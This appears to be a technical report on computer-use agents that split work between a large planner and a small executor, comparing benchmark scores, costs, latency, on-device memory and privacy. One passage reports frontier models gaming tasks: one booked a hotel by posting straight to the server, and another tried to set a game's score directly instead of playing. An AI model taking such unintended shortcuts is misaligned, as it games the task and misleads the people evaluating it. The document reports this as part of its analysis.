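| Gemini 4 Argon | – | 69.2% | offline subset, best of three runs |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31.4% | 68.3% | run by Snorkel AI |
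| Muse Spark 1.3 | 32.0% | 66.9% | Meta's own run |
| Navigator n2 | – | 65.2% | Yutori's own run |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.3% | 62.7% | run by Snorkel AI |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | run by the benchmark's developers |

Yutori published no completion rate for n2. The two models with partial scores closest to n2's, Muse Spark 1.3 and GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 32.0% and 27.3% of tasks, so around 30% is a reasonable guess. But partial scores only loosely track completion rates. Sai, the newest agent from the makers of Agent S3, has a higher partial score than Opus 5 but completes fewer tasks.

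The conditions also make small differences unreliable. Vellum, a software company, lists a 39.6% completion rate for Opus 5, citing Anthropic's launch figures. That is about eight percentage points higher than Snorkel AI measured. The benchmark's tasks and grading also changed between releases.

The 27-billion-parameter model n2 is competitive with frontier models on long desktop tasks, but it needs many steps. On Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026), n2 scored 45.5% with 150 steps, 62.0% with 300 and 65.2% with 500. GPT-5.5 scored 46.7% with 150 steps and gained less than three points from the additional steps.

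Evaluations of newer models use OSWorld 2.1. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports partial scores on the benchmark's offline set of 89.3% for Fable 5.2, 87.2% for Claude Opus 5.5, 81.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 79.5% for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI has since followed with GPT-6.2 Astra. Comparing these figures with OSWorld 2.0 scores would overstate progress, because the same Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra models each score about six or seven points higher on 2.1 than on 2.0.

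### Why desktops are harder for a small executor

Desktop controls can be much smaller than those on a phone, and they are even harder to click accurately when the model receives a shrunken screenshot, which is often done to save computation. If the harness reduces a screen from 3,840 to 1,280 pixels across, a toolbar icon 24 pixels wide shrinks to 8. A five-pixel error in the model's answer then becomes 15 pixels on the real screen, so a click aimed at the icon's centre can miss, because the edge is only 12 pixels away. The openJiuwen agent avoids this by taking a full-resolution screenshot of one window and choosing where to click within it. A small executor could do the same if the planner names the right window.

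Agent S2 does not use its visual grounder to locate spreadsheet cells or select passages of text, because these targets are hard to identify by appearance. Cell D17 may be an empty rectangle among hundreds of identical ones, so a model has to trace its row and column to the edges of the sheet. Selecting a passage requires finding the exact positions between letters where it starts and ends.

Dragging is similarly difficult because it requires two points. BiGrounder-4B finds 66.6% of the targets on ScreenSpot-Pro. If a drag required two such targets and the model's errors were independent, it would find both about 44% of the time. It also couldn't correct the movement halfway, as a person can, because it receives only the screenshot taken before the drag.

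Desktop tasks don't necessarily need more kinds of action than phone tasks. *OmegaUse* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gives its agent nine kinds on desktops and ten on phones. But the desktop actions are more open-ended. One of them is the keyboard shortcut, which covers hundreds of combinations whose effects vary between programs. A single and a double click on the same file can also do different things, so an executor that picks the right position may still pick the wrong action.

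OmegaUse scored 74.2% on steps in Chinese phone apps and 55.9% on routine tasks in Ubuntu. The two tests contain different tasks, so the platform may explain only part of the gap, and training data may explain some of it too. Zhang and colleagues found that nearly 40% of 1.66 million public grounding examples had misplaced boxes or ambiguous instructions. A box ten pixels off still covers most of a large phone button but may miss a desktop icon entirely.

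Finally, professional programs require knowledge that isn't on the screen. OSWorld 2.0 includes a video editor, an audio workstation and a program for writing sheet music. In a pairing that uses step instructions, the planner has to identify the menu that contains a function, and the executor only has to find that menu on the screen. This suits a small executor, but the executor can't correct a planner whose knowledge comes from an older version of the program. If the planner assigns subtasks instead, the executor needs its own knowledge of the program.

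Even a frontier model can misinterpret a simple convention. Without the preliminary pass, the openJiuwen agent failed one task that better grounding would not have fixed, because it took "the current directory" to mean the home folder instead of the open terminal's folder.

Large models have become much better at locating targets on screen, the job usually given to the executor. According to MindStudio, a company that sells agent-building tools, OpenAI's score on ScreenSpot-Pro rose from 76.9% to 92.7% with GPT-6 Astra. Jedi could add 28 points to o3 because o3 could barely operate a screen, but a small grounder has far less to add to a planner that already finds nine targets in ten.

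### Scripts instead of clicks

Many desktop tasks don't need a grounder. Yutori's example is renaming 100 photos. An agent working through the screen has to right-click each file, choose Rename, type the name and press Enter, which takes about 400 actions. If each action succeeded 99% of the time and the agent never recovered from an error, it would finish the job less than 2% of the time. A short script can rename all the files with one command.

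The openJiuwen team instructs its agent to use code when the result belongs in a file, and the screen when an open application must hold the result. To change the font throughout a saved document, the agent can edit the file. To leave a particular browser page open for the user, it has to operate the browser. The agent also reads saved files back from the disk, so it doesn't have to judge from a screenshot whether the font changed.

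It is hard to tell from the leaderboard how much scripts add to the score because the agents differ in other ways. With GPT-5 and 50 steps, UiPath's agent, which cannot write code, scored 53.6%, while OS-Symphony, which can, scored 65.8%. With Claude Opus 4.5 and 100 steps, UiPath's agent scored 67.1%, while two agents that can write code, Agent S3 and VLAA-GUI, scored 66.0% and 76.3%. Access to code evidently helps, but the agent also has to know when to use it. Yutori notes that models sometimes persist with the wrong method or keep switching between methods without making progress.

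In a pairing, scripts move work from the executor to the planner or a coding model. The small model has fewer actions to carry out, but the remaining ones are likely to be more visual, such as placing an object on a canvas or dealing with an unfamiliar dialog. If the executor was trained mostly on ordinary buttons, scripts would take over the work it does best.

Steelman Labs argues that frontier models rely on scripts because they operate the interface badly. In one OSWorld 2.0 task, GPT-5.5 booked a hotel suite by reading the website's code and sending the reservation straight to its server. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to set a game's score directly instead of playing. The company also says that many frontier models fail simple browser games that over 95% of people can complete. It has a commercial interest in this argument because it is building a split agent in which a fast "manipulator"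 model handles the screen.

*OSWorld 2.0* identifies a different main problem. It reports that agents carry out individual actions well but forget constraints, miss messages that arrive during the task, and make guesses when they should ask the user. Those are failures of planning and memory, which a better executor wouldn't fix. The two accounts are partly compatible, since an agent that avoids difficult clicks will look competent at the clicks it does make.

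OSWorld scores can't settle the question because, as Epoch AI points out, the original benchmark does not penalise agents for completing a task by an unintended route, such as a script. A better test of the executor would run the same tasks with scripts disabled, once with a frontier model alone and once with that model and a small grounder. The difference would matter most for software that an agent can safely operate only through its interface, such as a remote desktop that sends the agent only an image.

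## What does a small executor save in money and time?

If the planner runs before every action, replacing a large executor with a small one saves little, because the planner accounts for most of the cost and delay. Calling the planner less often saves much more. A small executor can also justify its cost by completing tasks that the large model would fail alone. But a single mid-sized model without a planner can now be about as cheap as a planner and executor together.

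### A simple cost model

Suppose a task takes N actions. The executor runs once per action and costs E per call. The planner runs once every k actions and costs P per call. The task then costs

C = N(P/k + E)

With step instructions, k is 1 and the cost is N(P + E). If a planner call costs 50 times as much as an executor call, the planner accounts for 98% of the total, so even a free executor would save only 2%.

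A large model working alone also makes one call per action. Each call costs about P, because the model reads the same screen and writes coordinates where a planner would write a description. The pairing is therefore cheaper only if P/k + E < P, which means

E < P(1 − 1/k)

When k is 1, the right-hand side is zero, so adding an executor always raises the cost of an attempt. When k is 2, the pairing is cheaper as long as an executor call costs less than half as much as a planner call.

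### A worked example

The planner price below comes from Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang (2025), in *OSWorld-Human*, a study of where desktop agents spend their time and money. The example makes these assumptions:

- **Task:** 20 actions, with no mistakes or retries.
- **Screenshot:** 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, with one token for each square of 28 by 28 pixels, as in Qwen2.5-VL. This comes to about 2,600 tokens.
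- **Planner call:** one screenshot, 2,400 tokens of instructions and written history, and 500 tokens of output. A large model working alone uses the same amounts.
- **Executor call:** one screenshot, 400 tokens of text and 50 tokens of output.
- **Planner price:** $2 per million input tokens and $8 per million output tokens, the price of o3 in 2025.
- **Executor price:** $1 per million tokens for a 72-billion-parameter model and $0.10 for a 3-billion one. Both are guesses. Abhyankar and colleagues give $0.30 for a 7-billion-parameter grounder.
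- **Caching:** no discount for input that the provider has already processed.

A planner call then costs 1.4 cents, a call to the large executor 0.3 cents, and a call to the small one 0.03 cents. The last row shows a single 27-billion-parameter model at the current price of Navigator n2, which Yutori sells for $0.50 per million input tokens and $4 per million output tokens.

| Design | Planner or single model | Executor | Total per task |
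|---|---|---|---|
| Large model alone | $0.280 | – | $0.280 |
| Large planner, 72B executor, k = 1 | $0.280 | $0.061 | $0.341 |
| Large planner, 3B executor, k = 1 | $0.280 | $0.006 | $0.286 |
| Large planner, 3B executor, k = 5 | $0.056 | $0.006 | $0.062 |
| 27B model alone | $0.090 | – | $0.090 |

Shrinking the executor from 72 to 3 billion parameters saves 16%. Planning every five actions instead of every action then saves another 78%. A more expensive planner would make the executor's size matter even less.

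Five actions per planner call may be optimistic. Zhang's phone agent, which hands subtasks to its executor, made about 3.5 times fewer large-model calls than a pairing that planned every action. At 3.5 actions per planner call, the pairing in the example would cost $0.086, almost the same as the 27-billion-parameter model alone. If the planner's price doubled, the pairing would need about seven actions per planner call to match that model's cost.

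The cost of a planner call also depends heavily on how much history it includes. If every call repeated all the earlier screenshots, the large model would process 594,000 input tokens over the 20 actions instead of 100,000, and the input would cost $1.19 instead of $0.20. Caching can remove most of that increase. If the provider charged a tenth of the normal price for repeated input, as Yutori does for n2, the input would cost about $0.22.

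### Cost per completed task

Failed attempts also cost money, so the average cost of a completed task is C/s, where s is the success rate. At k = 1, the small executor in the example adds 2% to the cost of an attempt, so it breaks even if it raises the success rate from 50% to just over 51%. The 72-billion-parameter executor would have to raise it to 61%.

The gain can be far larger when the planner is bad at clicking. On OSWorld-Verified, o3 completed 23.0% of tasks alone and 51.0% with the Jedi-7B grounder. If each attempt took 20 actions at the example's prices and the grounder cost $0.30 per million tokens, a completed task would cost $0.58 instead of $1.22.

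C/s counts only the model calls as the cost of a failure, but someone may also have to notice the failure and repair the damage. In the example, planning every five actions saves $0.22 per task. If it also lowers the success rate by ten percentage points, the saving disappears once an average failure costs the user more than $2.24, which can be the cost of a few minutes of an employee's time.

### The cost of a missed click

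A cheap executor becomes expensive to use if its mistakes lead to more planner calls. If it hits its target with probability q and the agent tries again after each miss, each action takes 1/q attempts on average. With the small executor and k = 1, raising q from 90% to 95% saves 1.7 cents per task, almost three times the executor's entire cost. Paying more for a better executor can therefore be worthwhile, but the 72-billion-parameter model would need to raise q from 80% to about 95% to justify its price.

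Real misses can be worse, because a grounder may repeat the same mistake. Abhyankar and colleagues describe a GTA1 run in which the agent had to make Bing the default search engine. The planner repeatedly gave the right instruction, but the grounder kept choosing a point near the browser's tabs instead of the settings panel. One such loop lasted 18 steps, took 27 minutes and cost $8.47.

The same pattern appeared in 23% of GTA1's failures. In tasks that failed after more than 50 steps, loops caused by grounding errors took up 66% of the steps. The agent recovered from 54% of its loops, abandoned its approach in 37% and reached the step limit in 9%. Adding a rule that changes the instruction after two or three identical misses would probably save more than switching to a cheaper grounder.

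### Where the waiting time goes

Abhyankar and colleagues timed Agent S2 and GTA1 on 39 OSWorld tasks. Agent S2 used GPT-4.1 as its large model, GTA1 used o3, and each ran a 7-billion-parameter grounder on one graphics processor.

| Stage | Agent S2 | GTA1 |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 53.5% | 74.6% |
| Reflecting on the last action | 33.6% | – |
| Judging proposed actions | – | 22.5% |
| Looking up similar tasks | 3.1% | – |
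| Grounding | 3.9% | 1.8% |
| Screenshots and actions | 3.3% | 1.1% |

An instant grounder would therefore have shortened the wait by less than 4%. The large models were slow partly because their prompts grew during the task, and late steps could take three times as long as early ones. An agent took 12 minutes to change the line spacing of two paragraphs, which should take a person under 30 seconds.

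GTA1's costs were split just as unevenly. The paper gives an average of $2.43 per task, but its token counts and prices work out to $307 for the 39 tasks, or about $7.87 each. Planning accounts for 84% of that total, judging for 16% and grounding for 0.4%. GTA1 is an extreme case because it makes at least four planning calls before every action.

The study is best known for finding that leading agents take 2.7 to 4.3 times as many steps as necessary. Two computer science students worked out a short route through each of the 369 OSWorld tasks, and Abhyankar and colleagues compared 16 agents with those routes. Their efficiency score for a completed task is the number of steps in the students' route divided by the number the agent took, and a failed task scores zero. They then lower the agent's average more if it spends more steps on tasks it fails.

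The figures of 2.7 and 4.3 come from dividing the best agent's success rate, 41.4%, by its two efficiency scores, 15.6% and 9.6%. They therefore include the penalty for failed tasks and aren't a direct count of extra steps. If failed runs used half the permitted steps on average, the excess on completed tasks would be closer to 1.3 and 2.2 times.

The lower score, 9.6%, comes from comparing the agent with routes that count several actions as one step if a person could choose them all from the same screenshot. For example, an agent could click a spreadsheet cell, type a formula and fill the column without looking again. Grouping reduces the average spreadsheet task from 13.2 steps to 4.5, but the average Chrome task only from 5.8 to 4.3, because web pages change more often. A planner without an executor that looks at the screen between actions could therefore issue about three actions per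 call in a spreadsheet, but little more than one in a browser.

### Time savings are smaller than money savings

The cost formula also works for time if P and E are the seconds per call. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* reports 6.4 seconds per call for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 2.6 seconds for EvoCUA-8B. For 20 actions, Sonnet alone would take 128 seconds. With EvoCUA as executor, the task would take 180 seconds at k = 1 and 78 seconds at k = 5. A grounder that writes only coordinates would add less time than EvoCUA, which also writes its reasoning.

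EvoCUA costs about a fiftieth as much per step as Sonnet but is only about two and a half times as fast. Even if the planner ran only once in a long task, EvoCUA could save at most about 59% of the time. A faster single model can give a similar speedup. Yutori (2026) found that its earlier browser model, Navigator n1, was 2.2 times as fast as Claude Opus 4.5. Navigator n1 took 3.6 seconds per step, so 20 actions would take 72 seconds.

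Extra work to improve an executor's aim can also use up the time the executor saves. Bai and colleagues cite RegionFocus, a method that zooms in on parts of the screen, which increased the overhead of a run by 66.8% on average. Agents that read the accessibility tree must also wait for it to be generated, which Abhyankar and colleagues found took 3 to 26 seconds on a desktop.

### What split and unsplit agents cost in practice

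*Step-level Optimization* gives the most detailed comparison of small and large models on the same tasks. Its agent is a cascade, in which one model at a time plans and acts. The small model works alone until a monitor detects that it is stuck or has failed a progress check, and then the large model takes over. The table shows results on OSWorld, with the last two columns calculated from the paper's figures for cost, success, seconds per call and steps.

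| Agent | Cost per task | Success rate | Cost per completed task | Model time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoCUA-8B | $0.022 | 43.3% | $0.05 | 80 s |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $0.881 | 58.1% | $1.52 | 163 s |
| Kimi K2.5 | $0.132 | 60.1% | $0.22 | 186 s |
| EvoCUA-8B and Sonnet 4.5 | $0.224 | 55.4% | $0.40 | 107 s |
| EvoCUA-8B and Kimi K2.5 | $0.051 | 58.2% | $0.09 | 113 s |

The cascade cut Sonnet's cost by 75% and Kimi's by 61%, and lowered the success rate by two or three percentage points. Model time fell less, by 34% and 39%. Kimi alone cost less than the cascade with Sonnet and completed more tasks, so switching to a cheaper large model helped even more than adding a small executor.

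The timing of planner calls matters as well as their number. When the large model checked progress at fixed intervals instead, the EvoCUA and Kimi cascade cost $0.07 per task and completed 55.1% of tasks. A fixed k is a useful simplification for estimating costs, but a real agent should call the planner when it needs help.

Splitting the work between a planner and an executor saves no money if both use the same expensive model. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) tested this with agents that work through text commands instead of the screen. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 in both roles, the split agent cost $0.80 per task, while the single agent cost $0.56. The split agent succeeded slightly more often, but not enough to make up for the 43% higher cost.

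The saving is much larger when the model that chooses the actions is small. *Surfer-H Meets Holo1* (2025) describes a web agent that uses one model to choose actions, another to locate targets and a third to check answers. With the 7-billion-parameter Holo1 choosing the actions, the agent completed 92.2% of WebVoyager tasks within ten attempts, at $0.13 per task. With GPT-4.1 choosing them, it completed 92.0% at $0.54 per task.

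*Beyond Sequential Interaction* tests a planner that runs much less often. GPT-5.4 assigns subtasks to up to five workers at once, then reads their written reports. Its prompts stay fairly short because they include no screenshots. The workers use Doubao Seed-1.8, a general model that is not especially small.

| Agent | Tokens per task | Success rate | Tokens per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|
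| Seed-1.8 alone | 0.38 million | 27.9% | 1.4 million |
| GPT-5.4 with Seed-1.8 workers | 0.81 million | 46.4% | 1.7 million |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone | 2.03 million | 33.5% | 6.1 million |

Adding the planner more than doubled Seed's token use, partly because Seed alone often stopped early with a wrong answer. On shopping tasks that both versions completed, Seed with the planner used only 12% more tokens than Seed alone. On web searches that both completed, it used more than four times as many, because the planner had to repeat instructions and earlier results for each worker. The five workers also didn't finish sooner than Seed alone. Their longest chain averaged 38.7 steps, compared with 36.7 for Seed alone.

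Some agents avoid most planner calls by turning familiar routines into programs. Bai and colleagues cite ActionEngine, which cut the cost of a task this way from $0.71 to $0.06 and the time from 237.5 to 118.3 seconds. The agent needs a map of the application before it can write such a program, so this method suits repeated work better than work in unfamiliar software.

Newer frontier models can also be fairly cheap on their own. *WebArena-Pro* (2026) reports the cost of 300 web tasks for several coding agents. GPT-6.1 Sol cost about $0.55 per task, Claude Opus 5.5 $1.29 and Qwen 3.8 Max Prime $2.30. These figures include retries, and the models ran in different harnesses, so they do not give a reliable ranking.

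### Navigator n2 and the price of long tasks

The prices below come from *OSWorld 2.0*, Yutori and *StateAct* (2026). *OSWorld 2.0* shows how much a long desktop task can cost, and *StateAct* presents a harness that uses program state before it relies on screenshots.

| Agent | Cost per task | Partial score | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, benchmark's harness | $72.40 | 54.8% | 20.6% |
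| GPT-5.5 | $25.50 | 49.5% | 13.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, StateAct | $7.80 | 61.6% | 26.9% |
| MiniMax M3 | $2.40 | 22.3% | 4.6% |
| Navigator n2 | $1.46 | 65.2% | not reported |

Navigator n2 cost about a fiftieth as much as Opus 4.8 in the benchmark's harness and had a higher partial score. Its cost per completed task is unknown, but if it completed 30% of tasks, a plausible rate given its partial score, each completed task would have cost about $5. Opus 4.8 cost about $350 per completed task, or $29 with StateAct.

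Part of n2's cost advantage comes from the expensive setup it was compared with. Opus 4.8 cost about $0.70 per turn in the benchmark's harness and $0.05 in StateAct. StateAct used more turns (155 instead of 103) but less than half as many output tokens. The drop in output can't fully explain a ninefold saving in total cost, so the input must also have become much cheaper, perhaps through shorter histories or more caching. A developer with an expensive agent should therefore check what each call contains before adding a small executor.

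Fewer calls don't always save much money, either. In the benchmark's harness, Opus 4.8 could choose several actions per turn and averaged 4.7. Turns fell from 190 to 103, but the cost fell only from $76.10 to $72.40. The model took two and a half times as many actions in total and wrote more in each turn. A planner that runs less often but writes longer plans could also save little.

A pairing can match n2's $1.46 only if it uses its planner sparingly. That amount would cover 29 calls to Opus 4.8 at StateAct's cost per turn, but only two at the benchmark harness's. A cheaper planner would allow more calls. At the worked example's prices, a 300-action task would cost less than $1.46 if the planner ran at most once every four actions.

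### Training costs

Training is a one-off cost, so it adds less to the price of each task as the agent performs more of them. Suppose training the small executor in the example costs $10,000. If the executor allows the agent to plan every five actions instead of every action, the savings cover the training cost after about 45,000 tasks. If it only replaces a 72-billion-parameter executor, and the agent calls the planner before every action, the savings cover the training cost after about 180,000 tasks.

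Wang and colleagues argue that one small model trained for several roles is cheaper than a set of specialists. They trained LAMO-3B on eight GPUs. In the first stage they used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model, and in the RL stage they froze the part of the model that processes images. They don't give the training time. The teacher models generated about 168,000 training examples, which would cost roughly $1,400 at the per-call prices in the example.

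A shared model also needs less memory on a server. At two bytes per parameter, LAMO-3B needs about 6 gigabytes whether it plays one role or four, while four separate models of that size would need 24. But Wang and colleagues overstate the resources specialists need when they describe Agent S2 as using several large executors. Of its executors, only the visual grounder can be a large model, and Abhyankar and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter one.

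Limiting RL to one half of the agent also saves money and time. Duan and colleagues trained their iPhone planner with RL but froze the grounder, so they didn't have to calculate updates for it, though it still had to run during every attempt.

The saving is probably modest, because the planner still needs live practice when the grounder is frozen. If all 512 virtual iPhones ran for 30 steps, one round of practice would require 15,360 judgments from Gemini. Each phone also took about ten seconds to reset, and Duan and colleagues had to train the critic for 15 rounds before the planner began to learn.

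The planner needed less training with step-by-step judgments. After 168 updates, it completed 25.5% of UINavBench tasks and 20.7% of AndroidWorld tasks. A version rewarded only at the end of each run took 336 updates to reach 21.6% and 19.8%. Duan and colleagues don't report the price of the extra Gemini calls, so it's unclear whether the total cost fell.

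## Can the small model work mostly on the device, without the large one?

A small model can do much of the work by itself, but most agents then complete fewer tasks. The agents below cut large-model calls by about 10% to 89%, and their task completion rates were 1 to 13 percentage points lower than those of agents that used a large model throughout. The published timings come mostly from desktop graphics cards, so it is less clear how fast the small models would run on a phone. A local model gives the user little privacy if the agent still uploads the screen.

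### A cloud plan carried out on the phone

Yi, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *EcoAgent*, describe a phone agent that calls its cloud planner, GPT-4o, once at the start and again only when something goes wrong. Two small models are meant to run on the phone:

1. The planner receives the user's request and a screenshot of the first screen. It writes a list of steps and, for each one, what the screen should show afterwards.
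2. The executor, which has 2 or 4 billion parameters, carries out the next step.
3. The observer, a general model with 2 billion parameters, compares the new screen with the planner's expectation and writes a short description of it.
4. If they match, the executor goes on to the next step. If not, the planner receives the descriptions of the screens so far and writes a new plan.

In one run, the agent was adding a contact when a permission dialog appeared that was not in the plan. The observer reported the mismatch, and the planner wrote a new plan. The task took nine steps and two planner calls. Using descriptions instead of screenshots keeps the second call short, since each description takes 50 to 150 tokens and a screenshot takes over 1,400.

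The table shows AndroidWorld results with the 4-billion-parameter executor. M3A is an agent from AndroidWorld's developers that uses GPT-4o throughout.

| Version | Success rate | Cloud calls per completed task |
|---|---|---|
| Executor alone | 4.3% | 0 |
| Executor with one plan | 19.0% | 1 |
| Executor, observer and new plans | 27.6% | 1.53 |
| M3A | 28.4% | 13.39 |

EcoAgent completed one task fewer than M3A and made 89% fewer cloud calls. It called the planner about once every 3.5 actions. The observer and the new plans added ten completed tasks, using about half a call each.

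The saving may be smaller in practice, because these averages cover only completed tasks and a failing run could trigger several new plans. Both success rates are very low by current standards. Zhang's phone agent, which uses newer models with a similar division of work, does far better.

### A local monitor that calls for help

A cascade, in which a large model takes over when a small one gets stuck, can also run with the small model on the phone and the large one in the cloud. *OpenPhone* (Jiang and Huang, 2025), an agent earlier called LightAgent, decides before each task when to start checking on the small model and how often, based on that model's past performance. For example, it might check at step 6 and every three steps after that. It checks for repeated actions, departures from the expected route and poor choices of action. If it finds any of these, the cloud model takes over for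 the rest of the task.

Zhou and colleagues built a similar system into MAI-UI in December 2025. A 2-billion-parameter model works on the device and a 32-billion-parameter model waits in the cloud:

1. The local model reads the screenshot and chooses an action. The device stores the request, the screenshots and the model's outputs.
2. Every few steps, the local model checks whether the run still fits the request. It looks for failed actions, repetition without progress, wrong input and other deviations.
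3. If the run is on course, the local model continues.
4. If the run has gone wrong and the current context contains nothing private, the local model writes a summary of the error. The device converts the stored history into the cloud model's format.
5. The cloud model reads the history and the summary, then finishes the task.

Suppose the local model types "milk, eggs" into the title field of a new note and then keeps tapping the text area without effect. The summary would include the title error, so the cloud model could correct it before continuing. Zhou and colleagues trained the local model to act, monitor, and write these summaries, while OpenPhone relies on prompts for its checks.

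| | OpenPhone | MAI-UI |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | AndroidLab, 138 phone tasks | AndroidWorld, 116 phone tasks |
| Small model | 3B | 2B |
| Large model | Gemini 2.5 Pro | MAI-UI-32B |
| Success, small model alone | 15.2% | 49.1% |
| Success, both models | 47.1% | about 65.5% |
| Success, large model alone | 56.5% | 73.3% |
| Steps taken by the small model | about 35% | 42.7% |
| Reported cut in cloud calls | about 10% | 42.7% |

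The 65.5% figure is calculated from MAI-UI's reported relative gain of 33.4%. OpenPhone's last two figures come from a sample of tasks run with several cloud models.

OpenPhone's small model took about a third of the steps but saved only a tenth of the cloud calls. By these figures, the two models together needed about 1.4 times as many steps as the cloud model alone, including the calls for monitoring, so many of the small model's steps were extra work. For MAI-UI, Zhou and colleagues give 42.7% as both the share of steps taken on the device and the cut in cloud calls. The two are equal only if the combined system takes as many steps as the cloud model alone, so MAI-UI's real saving could well be smaller.

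MAI-UI completed 47 of the tasks (40.5%) entirely on the device. The same small model completed 57 when it ran alone, so the monitor may have called the large model on about ten tasks that the small model could have finished.

Even so, the monitor was useful. When Zhou and colleagues switched to the cloud model at random, but as often as the monitor did, the success rate was 7.7% lower. This probably means percentage points, in which case the difference would be nine tasks, about half of what the cloud model added. Without the error summary, the system completed eight fewer tasks.

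### A gate for each action

A gate chooses a model for each action rather than switching models only after a run goes wrong. *Lightweight Neural App Control* (Christianos, Papoudakis and colleagues, 2025) describes an early example, LiMAC, which uses two small models. The first has 520 million parameters and picks the type of action. For a click, it also represents each element on the screen as a list of numbers and selects the element whose list is closest to its own output. The second, a VLM with at most 2 billion parameters, generates the text needed to type or open an app.

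The VLM handled fewer than 15% of the actions in the test data. The note task would need it more often, for three of its six actions: opening the app, typing the title and typing the text. The first model is fast because it chooses an action in one pass rather than writing its answer token by token.

On recorded phone tasks, LiMAC chose the right action up to 19% more often than fine-tuned VLMs and up to 42% more often than agents using GPT-4o. It took as little as 3 seconds per task on average, about 30 times faster than a GPT-4o agent. It needs no cloud model, but it chooses which of its models to use only by the type of action, so a difficult click still goes to the smallest one.

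*Do I Need the Cloud?* (Younesi, 2026) tests an agent that uses estimated uncertainty to decide when a small model should hand an action to a larger one. The agent calls tools for calendars, email and files without using a screen, so the results may not carry over to GUI agents. A 1.5-billion-parameter model proposes each action, and a small classifier estimates the chance that it is wrong from signals such as the model's confidence, earlier errors and whether repeated attempts agree. If the action is probably right, the agent carries it out. If it is doubtful, the small model tries again, and if it is probably wrong, a 7-billion-parameter model takes over. The small model resumes with the next action, whereas in MAI-UI the cloud model keeps control.

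On 100 tasks with several steps each, the results were:

| Who chose the actions | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Small model only | 48% |
| Larger model for a random 30% of actions | 60% |
| Larger model for the 30% chosen by the gate | 69% |
| Larger model only | 82% |

The gate recovered more than 60% of the gap between the two models, but its lead over random choice could be due to chance (p = 0.108). On a separate set of single-step tasks with a stronger 3-billion-parameter local model, the gate did no better than random choice (90.4% versus 90.8%), and the local model alone scored 88.5%. A gate is most useful when the local model makes many mistakes that the larger one would avoid.

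*Coati* uses a gate between a fast model and a larger one in real phone apps. Its control program lists the possible actions on the screen, and the fast model picks one. By default, the larger model takes over to enter text, change apps, or deal with repeated failures and uncertain choices. Coati also checks for missing or wrong values before tapping a button such as Send or Pay.

On an Android 16 phone, Coati completed all 27 test runs and waited for 76% fewer large-model calls. The cut in total calls is smaller because the large model also plans in the background at the start and on each new page. Median time on a set of everyday tasks fell by 39%, with similar success. For repetitive work, such as applying one action to every item in a list, the large model plans the action once and the control program repeats it. Three of four such tasks ran 2.8 to 5.4 times faster.

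Users install the Coati app on their phones, but its main model in the AndroidWorld tests, Gemini 3.8 Flash, runs in the cloud. The tests therefore show how rarely an agent may need to wait for its larger model, but they don't measure how much a phone can compute.

### Memory and speed

The memory a model's parameters need is simple to calculate:

gigabytes = billions of parameters × bits per parameter / 8

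The model also needs memory for its key-value cache, which stores data about the tokens it has read. The figures in the table are for a screenshot of 1,080 by 2,400 pixels and a 16-bit cache. Qwen2.5-VL-3B encodes that screenshot as about 3,300 tokens, each using about 37 kilobytes of cache, while Qwen3-VL-8B encodes it as about 2,500 tokens, each using about 147 kilobytes.

| Model | Parameters at 16 bits | Parameters at 4 bits | Cache for one screenshot | Cache for five |
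|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 6 GB | 1.5 GB | 0.12 GB | 0.6 GB |
| 8B | 16 GB | 4 GB | 0.37 GB | 1.9 GB |

The 8-billion-parameter model can't run at 16 bits on a phone with 12 gigabytes of memory. At 4 bits it fits, but it takes more than a third of the memory, leaving the rest for the operating system and the apps it is using. The 3-billion-parameter model is much easier to fit. Real model files are somewhat larger than these round numbers suggest, and reducing a model to 4 bits can lower its accuracy, so a benchmark score at 16 bits may not hold on the phone.

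The number of local models matters too. EcoAgent's executor and observer together have 6 billion parameters and need 3 gigabytes at 4-bit precision, while MAI-UI-2B both acts and monitors in about 1 gigabyte. Yi and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that it was still difficult to run all of EcoAgent's small models on phones.

Keeping old screenshots uses more memory, so OpenPhone stores the last 10 to 20 steps as text. Bai and colleagues cite a case in which five screenshots used more than 80 gigabytes on a graphics processor. The cache alone would be far smaller for the models in the table, so that figure probably includes temporary memory used while processing the images.

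Memory also limits speed, because a model normally has to read all its parameters to generate each token. If a phone can read 60 gigabytes per second, a 4-bit model with 3 billion parameters can generate at most 40 tokens per second, and one with 8 billion at most 15. A 50-token answer would take at least 1.3 seconds with the smaller model and 3.3 seconds with the larger one. An answer with 400 tokens of reasoning and action would take at least 10 and 27 seconds, respectively. Reading the screenshot takes additional time.

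This creates a problem for small models that need to reason before they act. A version of OpenPhone's local model trained without reasoning completed 12 AndroidLab tasks, compared with 21 for the full version. Shorter answers would save time, but the model would fail more often.

Response times measured on real phones are hard to find. Jiang and Huang tested on desktop graphics cards, where a 7-billion-parameter model took about 50% longer to respond than their 3-billion-parameter one. They expect a wider gap on phones. Bai and colleagues cite 4.3 seconds per step for V-Droid, an agent with an 8-billion-parameter model, but they don't state the hardware, so the figure isn't evidence of how fast the agent would run on a phone.

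### What leaves the phone

GoClick runs its grounder on the phone but sends every screenshot to a planner in the cloud. The company that runs the planner can therefore see everything the agent sees, so running the grounder locally adds no privacy. The same is true of any agent whose cloud planner looks at every screen.

EcoAgent uploads only the first screenshot. If a step fails, it sends descriptions of the later screens. These can be as private as an image because the observer includes text from the screen, which might contain a message or a bank balance.

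MAI-UI uploads no screens for the tasks it completes locally. For the others, a privacy monitor can block the switch to the cloud. In the published example, the local model keeps tapping a login button without entering the password. The progress monitor signals a switch to the cloud, but the privacy monitor detects login details and keeps the task on the device, where the local model eventually corrects itself. One example doesn't show how reliably the privacy monitor detects private content or how often the local model recovers. If private content blocked every switch, success would fall to about 49%, the small model's own rate. After a switch, the cloud model receives the history and the later screens, which may also be private.

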